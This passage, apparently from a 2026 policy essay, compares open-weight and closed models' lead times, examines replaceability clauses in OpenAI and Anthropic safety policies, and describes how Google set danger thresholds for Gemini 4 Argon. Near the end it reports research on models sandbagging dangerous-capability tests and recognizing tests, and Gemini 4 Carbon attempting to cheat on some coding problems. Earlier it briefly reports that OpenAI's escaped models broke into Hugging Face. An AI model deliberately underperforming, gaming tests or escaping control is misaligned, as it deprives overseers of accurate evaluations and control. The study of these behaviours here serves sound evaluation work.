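Researchers usually measure lead time by taking an open-weight model and finding the date when a closed model first scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. For hacking, AISI had models attempt 70 short problems and attack simulated company networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cyber ability.

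| Measurement in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight models | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | Overall trend | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

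In the newest figures, from December 3, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's chosen index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so estimates made at different times can differ by months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about three months behind Kimi.

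The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or very similar ones, which raises scores more than the underlying skill. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far behind open models are.

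All these methods also measure from the date a closed model becomes public. The developer may have had the ability internally well before then, so its head start may be longer than these methods estimate.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On the short problems, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts this result less because it has fewer such simulations and because a model may stall for lack of either planning or hacking skill.

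In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap between open and closed models was 6 to 10 months. It had clearly narrowed by July 2026, but the July measurement could not show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's October estimate covers a newer open model, GLM-5.3, and is near the top of AISI's range. Barry and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap has widened again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

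Open models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other fields. For hacking, a developer that keeps an ability closed can expect about half a year before an open model matches it. The later discussion of replaceability covers whether that delay is worth the drawbacks of keeping the ability closed.

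### Openness against limits

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, argues for openness largely out of concern about concentrated power. It sees the same danger in a few companies renting out AI as in one company's earlier attempt to control access to the web. Its report describes a Māori broadcaster building speech models under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

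These are good examples of what people do with models they own. The models are also small or specialized, and a narrowly written limit on the most capable hacking models would not affect them. Mozilla's argument about power is harder to address with a narrow limit, because companies with exclusive control of the strongest models keep their advantage no matter how many small models other people own.

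Researchers have a more practical reason to want open weights, because some safety research requires inspecting or changing a model's parameters, which is impossible when the model is available only as a service. AISI says some of its own team's work on model transparency is research of this kind, though it also calls the open release of highly cyber-capable models a persistent and irreversible risk.

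The two sides clash most directly over security, since both claim to be protecting the same people. When OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI thinks that is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. He wants developers to keep dangerous capabilities closed, which US officials have not required. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The government's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones.

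Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, quantifies Papadatos's argument about speed using Mozilla's Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before the updated browser reaches users, so for a while anyone can read the fix and work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. A head start of several months would help Mozilla fix old flaws, but every new fix creates another short period of exposure. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 now, so Mozilla's best protection is delivering fixes to users faster.

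## The argument that others will build it anyway

In 2019, the two students who copied GPT-2 argued that OpenAI's restraint achieved little because others could build the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since written versions of this replaceability claim into their own safety policies, where it affects when they may loosen a safeguard or continue training a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

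OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI writes that if it can rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require."

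OpenAI reasoned that if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, the release could raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI may then relax its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

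Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The obvious objection is that a company's safety rules should not depend on its least careful competitor. OpenAI itself wrote that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, so it promised to stay more protective.

That promise prevents one kind of race. Suppose two companies both have this clause and one has weaker safeguards. The more protective company may lower its safeguards to just above the other's level, but the other then has no grounds to lower its own. This limit fails if there is a careless third company, because both can then lower their safeguards to just above that company's level. Being more protective than a developer with almost no safeguards is easy, so the judgment about overall risk matters most, and OpenAI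 makes that judgment itself.

Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and none of the clause's conditions apply to that decision.

The danger levels are harder to weaken. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot make the same ability look harmless. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly compares help with novel biological weapons to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops developers from using each release to justify the next, but OpenAI fixes the baseline only when deciding whether a model is dangerous and lets it move when deciding how much protection the model needs.

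The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in late September that the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices, so the 2025 clause appears to remain in force.

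### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) never to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic said the promise applied whether or not other developers did the same, although the company had always kept the right to revise it.

Anthropic made that revision in version 3, released in February 2026. It now distinguishes between the measures it expects to take regardless of what its rivals do and its recommendations for the whole industry. In version 3.4, from July 2026, it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally," referring to the recommendations.

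Anthropic describes AI risk as a collective action problem because the overall risk depends on what many developers do. It argues that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

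Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If every relevant competitor can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises depend on strong evidence about other companies' private work. They also cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. A model that was dangerous only because it could help with hacking or biology would get safeguards but would not trigger a promised delay.

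Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such a race.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* described its first reaction as "rather negative" but noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection and had added public reports on its models' overall risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

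Anthropic's candor has some value, because if it would have abandoned the old promise under pressure, outsiders are better off knowing now. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise based on a forecast.

### Four claims in one

The argument that others will build it anyway usually combines four claims. Each needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while the rest are false.

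| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it | Independent teams reach the ability with public methods | The work needs data, equipment or computing that few others have |
| They will do so soon | Rivals quickly match abilities they have never had access to | Rivals fall behind when the leader releases nothing |
| They will be less careful | Outside testers defeat their safeguards more easily | Their safeguards do as well or better in the same tests |
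| Our restraint will not affect them | They keep the same pace and rules after a leader holds back | They copy the restraint, or slow down without the leader's work to learn from |

Experience, including the students' copy of GPT-2, mostly supports the claim that someone else will build the same capability. But a rival that builds it may also withhold it, and then the public is no closer to having it. A developer that uses this argument to justify a release needs to show that someone else will *release* the same capability, with safeguards no better than its own.

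OpenAI predicted in a cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. The measured gap of about half a year supports this. However, researchers measured that gap using closed models that people outside the company could already use. Rivals can study such a model and train on its answers (distillation). They might need longer to match an ability that nobody outside the company had ever used, so the gap may understate how long withholding it would delay them.

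Whether rivals are less careful depends on which rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Nine of the policies had conditions for halting a release, and eight had them for halting development. Anthropic's was among the eight, but the company dropped that promise two months later, so a written rule is weak evidence about future conduct. Outside tests of what each company's safeguards block are more useful. Developers are poor judges of how careful they are compared with rivals, since each can believe it is the responsible one.

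The claim that restraint will not affect rivals is the weakest supported, at least for measures that demand little of a company. In its framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own reports on capabilities and safeguards, and says that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and a little over two years later eleven other companies had one. Government pressure contributed, with sixteen companies promising such policies at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic also intends to promote its industry recommendations partly through "example-setting", which would be pointless if its conduct had no effect on others. None of this shows that rivals would copy a pause, which demands far more of a company than a reporting procedure does.

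### What a delay is worth

Even if rivals will certainly catch up, a delay can be worth having. Suppose that releasing a model adds 10 units of expected harm and 4 of benefit a month, and that rivals will release an equivalent in 6 months. After that, the harm and the benefit arrive whatever the first developer does. By withholding the model, the developer avoids 6 units of net harm a month for 6 months, a gain of 36. If it also hands the lead to a careless rival, at a cost of 20, the gain falls to 16. In general:

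gain from withholding = lead time × (monthly harm − monthly benefit) − cost of losing the lead

| Situation | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals match in 6 months | 6 × (10 − 4) | 36 |
| Rivals match in 6 months and a careless one takes the lead | 36 − 20 | 16 |
| Rivals match in 3 months and a careless one takes the lead | 18 − 20 | −2 |
| Rivals match at once | 0 × (10 − 4) | 0 |
| Rivals match at once and a careless one takes the lead | 0 − 20 | −20 |

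With these numbers and a cost of 20, withholding is worthwhile if the lead time is longer than about 3.3 months. Delay gains nothing if the lead time is zero, which is in effect what people assume when they say restraint is pointless. For hacking, the lead time is well above zero.

The calculation also assumes that everyone knows when rivals will catch up. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance they need 6 months and a 20% chance they need 24. Leaving aside the downside of losing the lead, the expected gain is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 144, or 57.6. Half of that comes from the 24-month case, so a developer that plans only for the most likely date will undervalue restraint.

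The cost of 20 is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on what the developer gives up. Anthropic's argument about losing the lead concerns a developer that stops training. A developer that only withholds a finished model loses revenue and customers, which may hurt it later, but it can still use the model in its own research. The replaceability claim is therefore stronger against a long halt in development than against a delayed release, and people often use evidence about one to argue against the other.

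A short halt may not set a developer back much either. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards.

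OpenAI stopped even though nobody had made its rivals stop too. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it still released Astra with stronger protections on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning. The episode shows that a leading company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but it is weak evidence of what a company would lose by slowing down for six months.

Developers can also limit a model to trusted users, which can be better than withholding it from everyone. Suppose trusted access lets security teams produce 3 of the 4 units of monthly benefit, with only 1 unit of harm. The monthly result is then a net benefit of 2 instead of a net harm of 6, so over 6 months the developer does 48 units better than with a full release. The gain can also outlast the delay, because a flaw that defenders fix in that time stays fixed after rivals catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance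 of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. OpenAI expects hacking ability to spread soon, and treats that as a reason to use the time well.

None of this is a reason to withhold a model whose benefits exceed its harms. If the monthly benefit were 12 instead of 4, six months of withholding would lose 12 units even if no rival ever took the lead.

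### The unilateralist's curse

The replaceability claim treats other developers as a reason to go ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg drew nearly the opposite lesson in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

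The unilateralist's curse arises when several actors can each take a step alone and each has to guess whether it would do good. Some will guess too optimistically, and since one actor is enough, the most optimistic one decides the outcome for everyone, even if all of them mean well. Suppose that releasing some model would be a mistake, and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of releasing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

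On these numbers, if one of the five developers makes sure that it will not release, the chance that any of them does falls from 41% to 34%. That reduction is modest, but the replaceability claim holds only if at least one of the other four is almost certain to release, and here probably none will.

The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. If all five developers relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would fall toward 10%. Commercial pressure raises the chance, because a developer that expects to profit has a reason to believe the optimistic estimate. The unilateralist's curse matters most for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights.

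Bostrom and colleagues suggested several remedies. Actors can share their evidence before anyone decides, or accept the judgment of a group or an institution. An actor that has to decide alone can demand stronger evidence than it would if nobody else could act. In the example, each developer would have to cut its chance of a mistake from 10% to about 2% to bring the group's risk back to 10%. A developer that is the only one in favor of a release should ask what the others have noticed, because their restraint is also evidence.

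The reverse problem appears when any one company or agency can block a release. The one with the most pessimistic guess then decides, and the group will stop too many harmless or useful releases. A joint decision, such as a majority vote, prevents whoever has the most extreme guess on either side from controlling the outcome.

### Whether replaceability excuses an act

Philosophers disagree about whether going first is acceptable even if a rival really would do the same thing, just as soon and just as badly.

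Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country should not do such research but says that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he could not simply dismiss this. Instead, he examined whether the scientist had the facts right. For instance, a refusal might influence colleagues, or taking the job might make the next compromise easier.

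Glover was less accepting of the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that people must count their fraction of a harm even when nobody can perceive it. A developer whose release adds slightly to a large shared risk is in a similar position to one of the bandits.

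Bernard Williams had used a similar case to make a stronger objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons, but he learns that a more eager colleague will get a weapons job if he turns it down. If only consequences matter, George should take the job and work slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what his colleague would do as for what he does himself, and gives too little weight to his deepest commitments. Many AI researchers have faced George's choice, and some have taken the job, reasoning that a less careful person would otherwise have it.

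Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. If five developers each release a dangerous model and each points to the other four, the excuse fails for all of them, without any appeal to personal integrity. The principle is less helpful to a developer deciding what to do after the other four have refused to stop.

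The excuse also has defenders. William MacAskill argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that people choosing a career should consider what would happen if someone else took the job. If the replacement would do the same harm, a person who takes a morally controversial job and gives much of the salary to effective charities may do more good than one who refuses it. His argument compares the whole outcome of taking the job with that of refusing it, so it works only if the replacement really is equivalent.

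AI developers rarely meet that condition. Glover's scientist has a replacement who can start at once, but a leading developer is usually months ahead of its rivals. So even for someone who cares only about consequences, the excuse doesn't cover harm done before rivals catch up. In the worked example, a developer that releases today is responsible for 36 units of net harm that nobody else would have caused.

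### When the prediction causes the race

Critics of the replaceability claim say it is partly self-fulfilling. A developer that expects rivals to go ahead has a reason to hurry, and rivals who see it hurry have a reason to do the same.

Suppose two companies each value joint restraint at 10, because both would prefer a slower and safer pace. A company that holds back alone gets 0, and one that releases gets 6 whatever the other does. A company therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. If both put the chance at 70%, both wait. If an executive's speech lowers both estimates to 50%, both release, and each can say afterwards that it was right about the other. Their releases do not prove that restraint was impossible, since both would have waited before the speech.

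This is why public statements about rivals matter, and why Anthropic's revision troubled people who agreed with its reasoning. Each company that says unilateral promises are unworkable makes the next one less likely to offer them. But the same arithmetic gives some support to conditional promises. A company that promises to hold back if others do can raise its rivals' estimates of the chance that others will hold back, without risking being the only one to do so, if those rivals can verify what it is doing.

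*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem between governments, namely how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is to make a promise damaging to break, for example by announcing it publicly. This might fail because the gains from breaking the promise could far outweigh the damage to the country's reputation, or because the people in charge, or their aims, might change. The paper also mentions that foreign governments afraid of American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

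Patell and Guest write about the risk of war, but the two obstacles also apply to companies. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. No outsider has to agree, and a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next promise would have to consider that. Patell and Guest add that adversaries may not need complete confidence, only enough to avoid an extreme response. In the two-company example, raising a rival's estimate from 50% to 65% would be enough.

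Researchers would need to know what rivals expected, and how they reacted when one developer held back, to test whether developers are racing because of their predictions about each other. Internal records from the weeks after OpenAI's August pause could show whether competitors sped up, slowed down or ignored it. OpenAI could also provide evidence if it invoked its competitor clause, because it would have to announce publicly that another developer's conduct had led it to relax its safeguards.

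Some rivals would build the capability whatever anyone else did, so predicting that they will is not self-fulfilling. A developer facing only such rivals cannot influence them by example, but it still has to estimate how many months behind they are.

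## How developers set danger thresholds: Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that the company itself has classed as dangerous. Each company makes that judgment under its safety framework, a set of published rules on capability thresholds and the protections they trigger. Google applied its framework to Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026.

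### Thirteen days of restricted access

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon on September 30 as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defense. Google said the same day that it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Outside Google, only members of the Fairwind Program, the company's trusted-access scheme for organizations that defend computer systems, could use Gemini 4 Argon. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that Fairwind opened on September 3 with a smaller model and had signed up more than 650 organizations by the end of the month. That is about 24 a day, so either the vetting was quick or Google had started it well before the program opened. Members included the security companies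 CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

Fairwind members and Google's teams got a version of Argon with the cyber guardrails removed. Google said it was holding back a public version because it was still strengthening the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. This is a weaker claim than saying the model was too dangerous to release at all.

Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13 and published its safety report the same day. Google repeated the pattern with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Deutscher (2026), in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*, reported on October 28 that Carbon would go to Fairwind members later that week, and Google made it generally available on November 10. Both models became available to the public 13 days after they were announced.

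Carbon is better at hacking than Argon. It set a record on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding weak points in complex software, and it is also better at repairing the flaws it finds. Two cases are not many, but the equal delays look more like a routine than like delays Google set according to each model's danger. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by about half a year, and Google used only a small part of that time. But the public did not get the version without guardrails, so defenders kept an advantage after October 13.

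### From a path to harm to a critical level

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers an earlier model, explains how the company derives them. Analysts first identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. They then define the critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need for that to happen.

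The danger threshold depends on which attacker the analysts have in mind, and someone at the company has to choose. For example, a criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital's network has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get in, and spread through the network before anyone notices. A group that can already do everything except write the exploit only needs a model that writes exploits, while beginners would need a model that does nearly all of it.

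The level describes the model without safeguards, so Google can still release a model that reaches it if the protection is good enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels similarly. The table gives shortened versions of the definitions the three companies used in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but it used these levels to make its decisions that year.

| Field | Google, critical level | OpenAI, High level | Anthropic |
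|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons |
| Hacking | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | No formal level |
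| AI research | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can replace any Google team working on AI | Is worth a skilled mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Can fully replace an entry-level remote researcher |

OpenAI and Anthropic base their thresholds on what a person with a given amount of skill could do with the model. Google's first two levels refer to expected harm, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. No laboratory test can measure that, so Google has to combine test results with an estimate of real-world conditions. Two careful analysts with the same test scores could therefore reach different conclusions.

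One of Google's two thresholds for AI research is a poor early warning. A model reaches it once it has sped up AI progress, so Google can confirm this only after the acceleration has begun.

Google also has levels below the critical level. In 2025 it used test scores called alert thresholds. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking that year, Google tested more often and sped up its work on protections. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels to the framework, but only in some fields, according to an update to a Google DeepMind post (2025). The company also says it applies some protections before a model reaches any critical level.

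### How Google assessed Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates misuse by people from loss of control, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Google examined three kinds of misuse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behavior in damaging ways

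For each risk area, Google set out threat models, compared Argon with the critical level, and brought in independent testers before reaching a conclusion. It also checked weapons and loss of control against the tracked levels. Hacking and manipulation have only the critical level in this assessment, so Google had no lower formal level for the ability that decided who got Argon first. The comparison with the critical level takes about two pages for hacking, five for weapons and eleven for manipulation.

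A low score is reassuring only if the model could not have done better. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They may use a version without trained refusals, give it tools such as a place to run code, improve the instructions, or train it further on similar tasks. They also let it try repeatedly. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, a tester who runs the task once will probably record a failure, but the chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

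The number of attempts matters more for hacking than for biology. An attacker who tries 30 exploits finds out almost immediately which one works. Someone with 30 laboratory protocols would need weeks to test each one, and might not be able to tell why one failed.

Google then tested Argon's safeguards separately from its abilities. Coverage tests checked whether the safeguards applied to the requests they were meant to stop. Another set measured how well they resisted jailbreaks and how severe a successful jailbreak would be. A company needs both results because a filter that is hard to defeat is of little use if it doesn't cover many of the dangerous subjects.

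Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. Riley reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, and that Google was using Argon's agents to rewrite older code in a safer programming language, in projects as large as an operating-system core of more than 800,000 lines. This is mostly ordinary engineering, so it does not contradict Google's finding, but a model can evidently take over much of a company's work without speeding up AI research as a whole.

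### Who decides

Google's February 2025 framework gave the decision to internal councils. When a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council or the company's Trust & Safety Compliance Council would review and approve a plan. If a model reached a critical level, Google would make it generally available only after the appropriate body accepted a written argument that the protections were adequate.

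The other two companies also make the decision internally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who decide, and a board committee can overrule them. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision on a model's level.

Outsiders had a limited role in Argon's release. Independent testers contributed evidence, and Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

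### The first precautionary findings

In 2025 companies began to apply stronger protections to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. Anthropic did so on May 22, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. It said it could not clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic training make biological or similar weapons. It had not determined that the model could do so.

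In one of the tests behind that decision, a small trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Both averages had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Anthropic had worked out beforehand that the risk would remain acceptable if the model improved scores by up to 2.8-fold, and that a 5-fold improvement would add significant risk.

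Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but Anthropic applied the stronger protections anyway because the margins of error were wide. If the true scores were 76% with the model and 12% without, the improvement was 6.3-fold. If they were 50% and 38%, it was only 1.3-fold. Both scores are unlikely to have been that far off in opposite directions, but a trial with about ten people in each group could not rule out an improvement well above 2.8-fold.

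The trial also could not have shown a 5-fold improvement, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only a 4-fold improvement. Its results could give reassurance or leave doubt, but they could not have confirmed the danger that Anthropic had defined.

On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer. The company treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

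The finding determined which protections each model got but did not stop its release. Anthropic added filters for weapons questions and tightened security around its model's weights, and OpenAI added monitoring of biology conversations. Each company announced the finding on the day it released its model.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

Under the older approach, a developer restricted a model once tests showed it was dangerous. If the results were unclear, it released the model unchanged. Under a precautionary rule, the developer adds safeguards when results are unclear, so if it runs weak tests, it has to pay for safeguards it may not need. This is a better incentive because the developer is the one able to improve the tests.

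But no test can rule anything out completely, and the phrase doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cause 50 units of harm, and that safeguards would cause 1 unit through lost revenue and wrongly refused users. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. If no adequate safeguard exists yet and the only protection is a halt that would cause 20 units of harm, the halt is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 40%.

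A developer that sees a 10% chance of danger should add the safeguards in the first case and keep going in the second. In both cases, it could truthfully say that it cannot rule out the danger. Outsiders would learn much more from even a rough published probability.

This also suggests why the precautionary findings of 2025 met little resistance inside the companies. They led to filters and security measures that were ready to use. OpenAI's August 2026 statement that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra was a harder case, because it led the company to pause some of its own research.

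Anthropic argued that putting stronger protections in place before it was certain they were needed would let it improve them through use and reduce their effect on ordinary users. The risk is that such precautions rarely end. A company that cannot rule out a danger in one model is unlikely to be able to rule it out in a more capable successor. Successive models then fall under the same level, and the important decisions concern the next level, for which protections may not exist.

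### Tests that models outgrow or recognize

Most tests of dangerous abilities are easier than causing the harm itself. A model that cannot answer written questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide someone through growing one, so a low score can rule out a danger. A high score is much weaker evidence that the danger exists, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed. Researchers call a test saturated when models begin to get nearly everything right. A saturated test can no longer rule out the danger, and it still cannot confirm it.

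In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard problems in Google's original hacking test. On a newer, harder test, it solved none of the 13 problems from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Replacing the test worked because a harder one was available. General benchmarks also need updating as models improve. Deutscher notes that the index on which Google reported Carbon's record score had just dropped some questions that had become too easy for frontier models.

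Companies that run out of harder tests have to rely more on judgment. In February 2026, when Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. The employees knew the work and the model better than any outsider, but they were judging their employer's product, and the answer affected what the company could do next.

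A model could also recognize a test and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that instructions alone could make leading models of the time fail questions about dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other subjects. If a model did this without being told to, the low scores that companies use to rule out a danger would be less reliable.

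Testers can train a model on a task to reveal an ability it may be hiding, since the ability is hard to keep hidden when training rewards its use. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models built to show their full ability only when a prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. This method works best when testers can supply correct answers, which they may not have for a complicated plan that nobody has ever carried out.

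Testers can also compare a suspicious score with the model's results elsewhere. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* does this for one lower score and finds sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) very unlikely because the model did well in other settings, but it criticizes Anthropic for not explaining its confidence that the score was real. Google examined sandbagging and awareness of testing when it assessed Argon's ability to help with weapons.

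Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. Google checked Carbon for this on a set of coding problems. Carbon tried to cheat on 0.4% of them and never succeeded, so cheating cannot have raised its score on that set.

### A company judging itself

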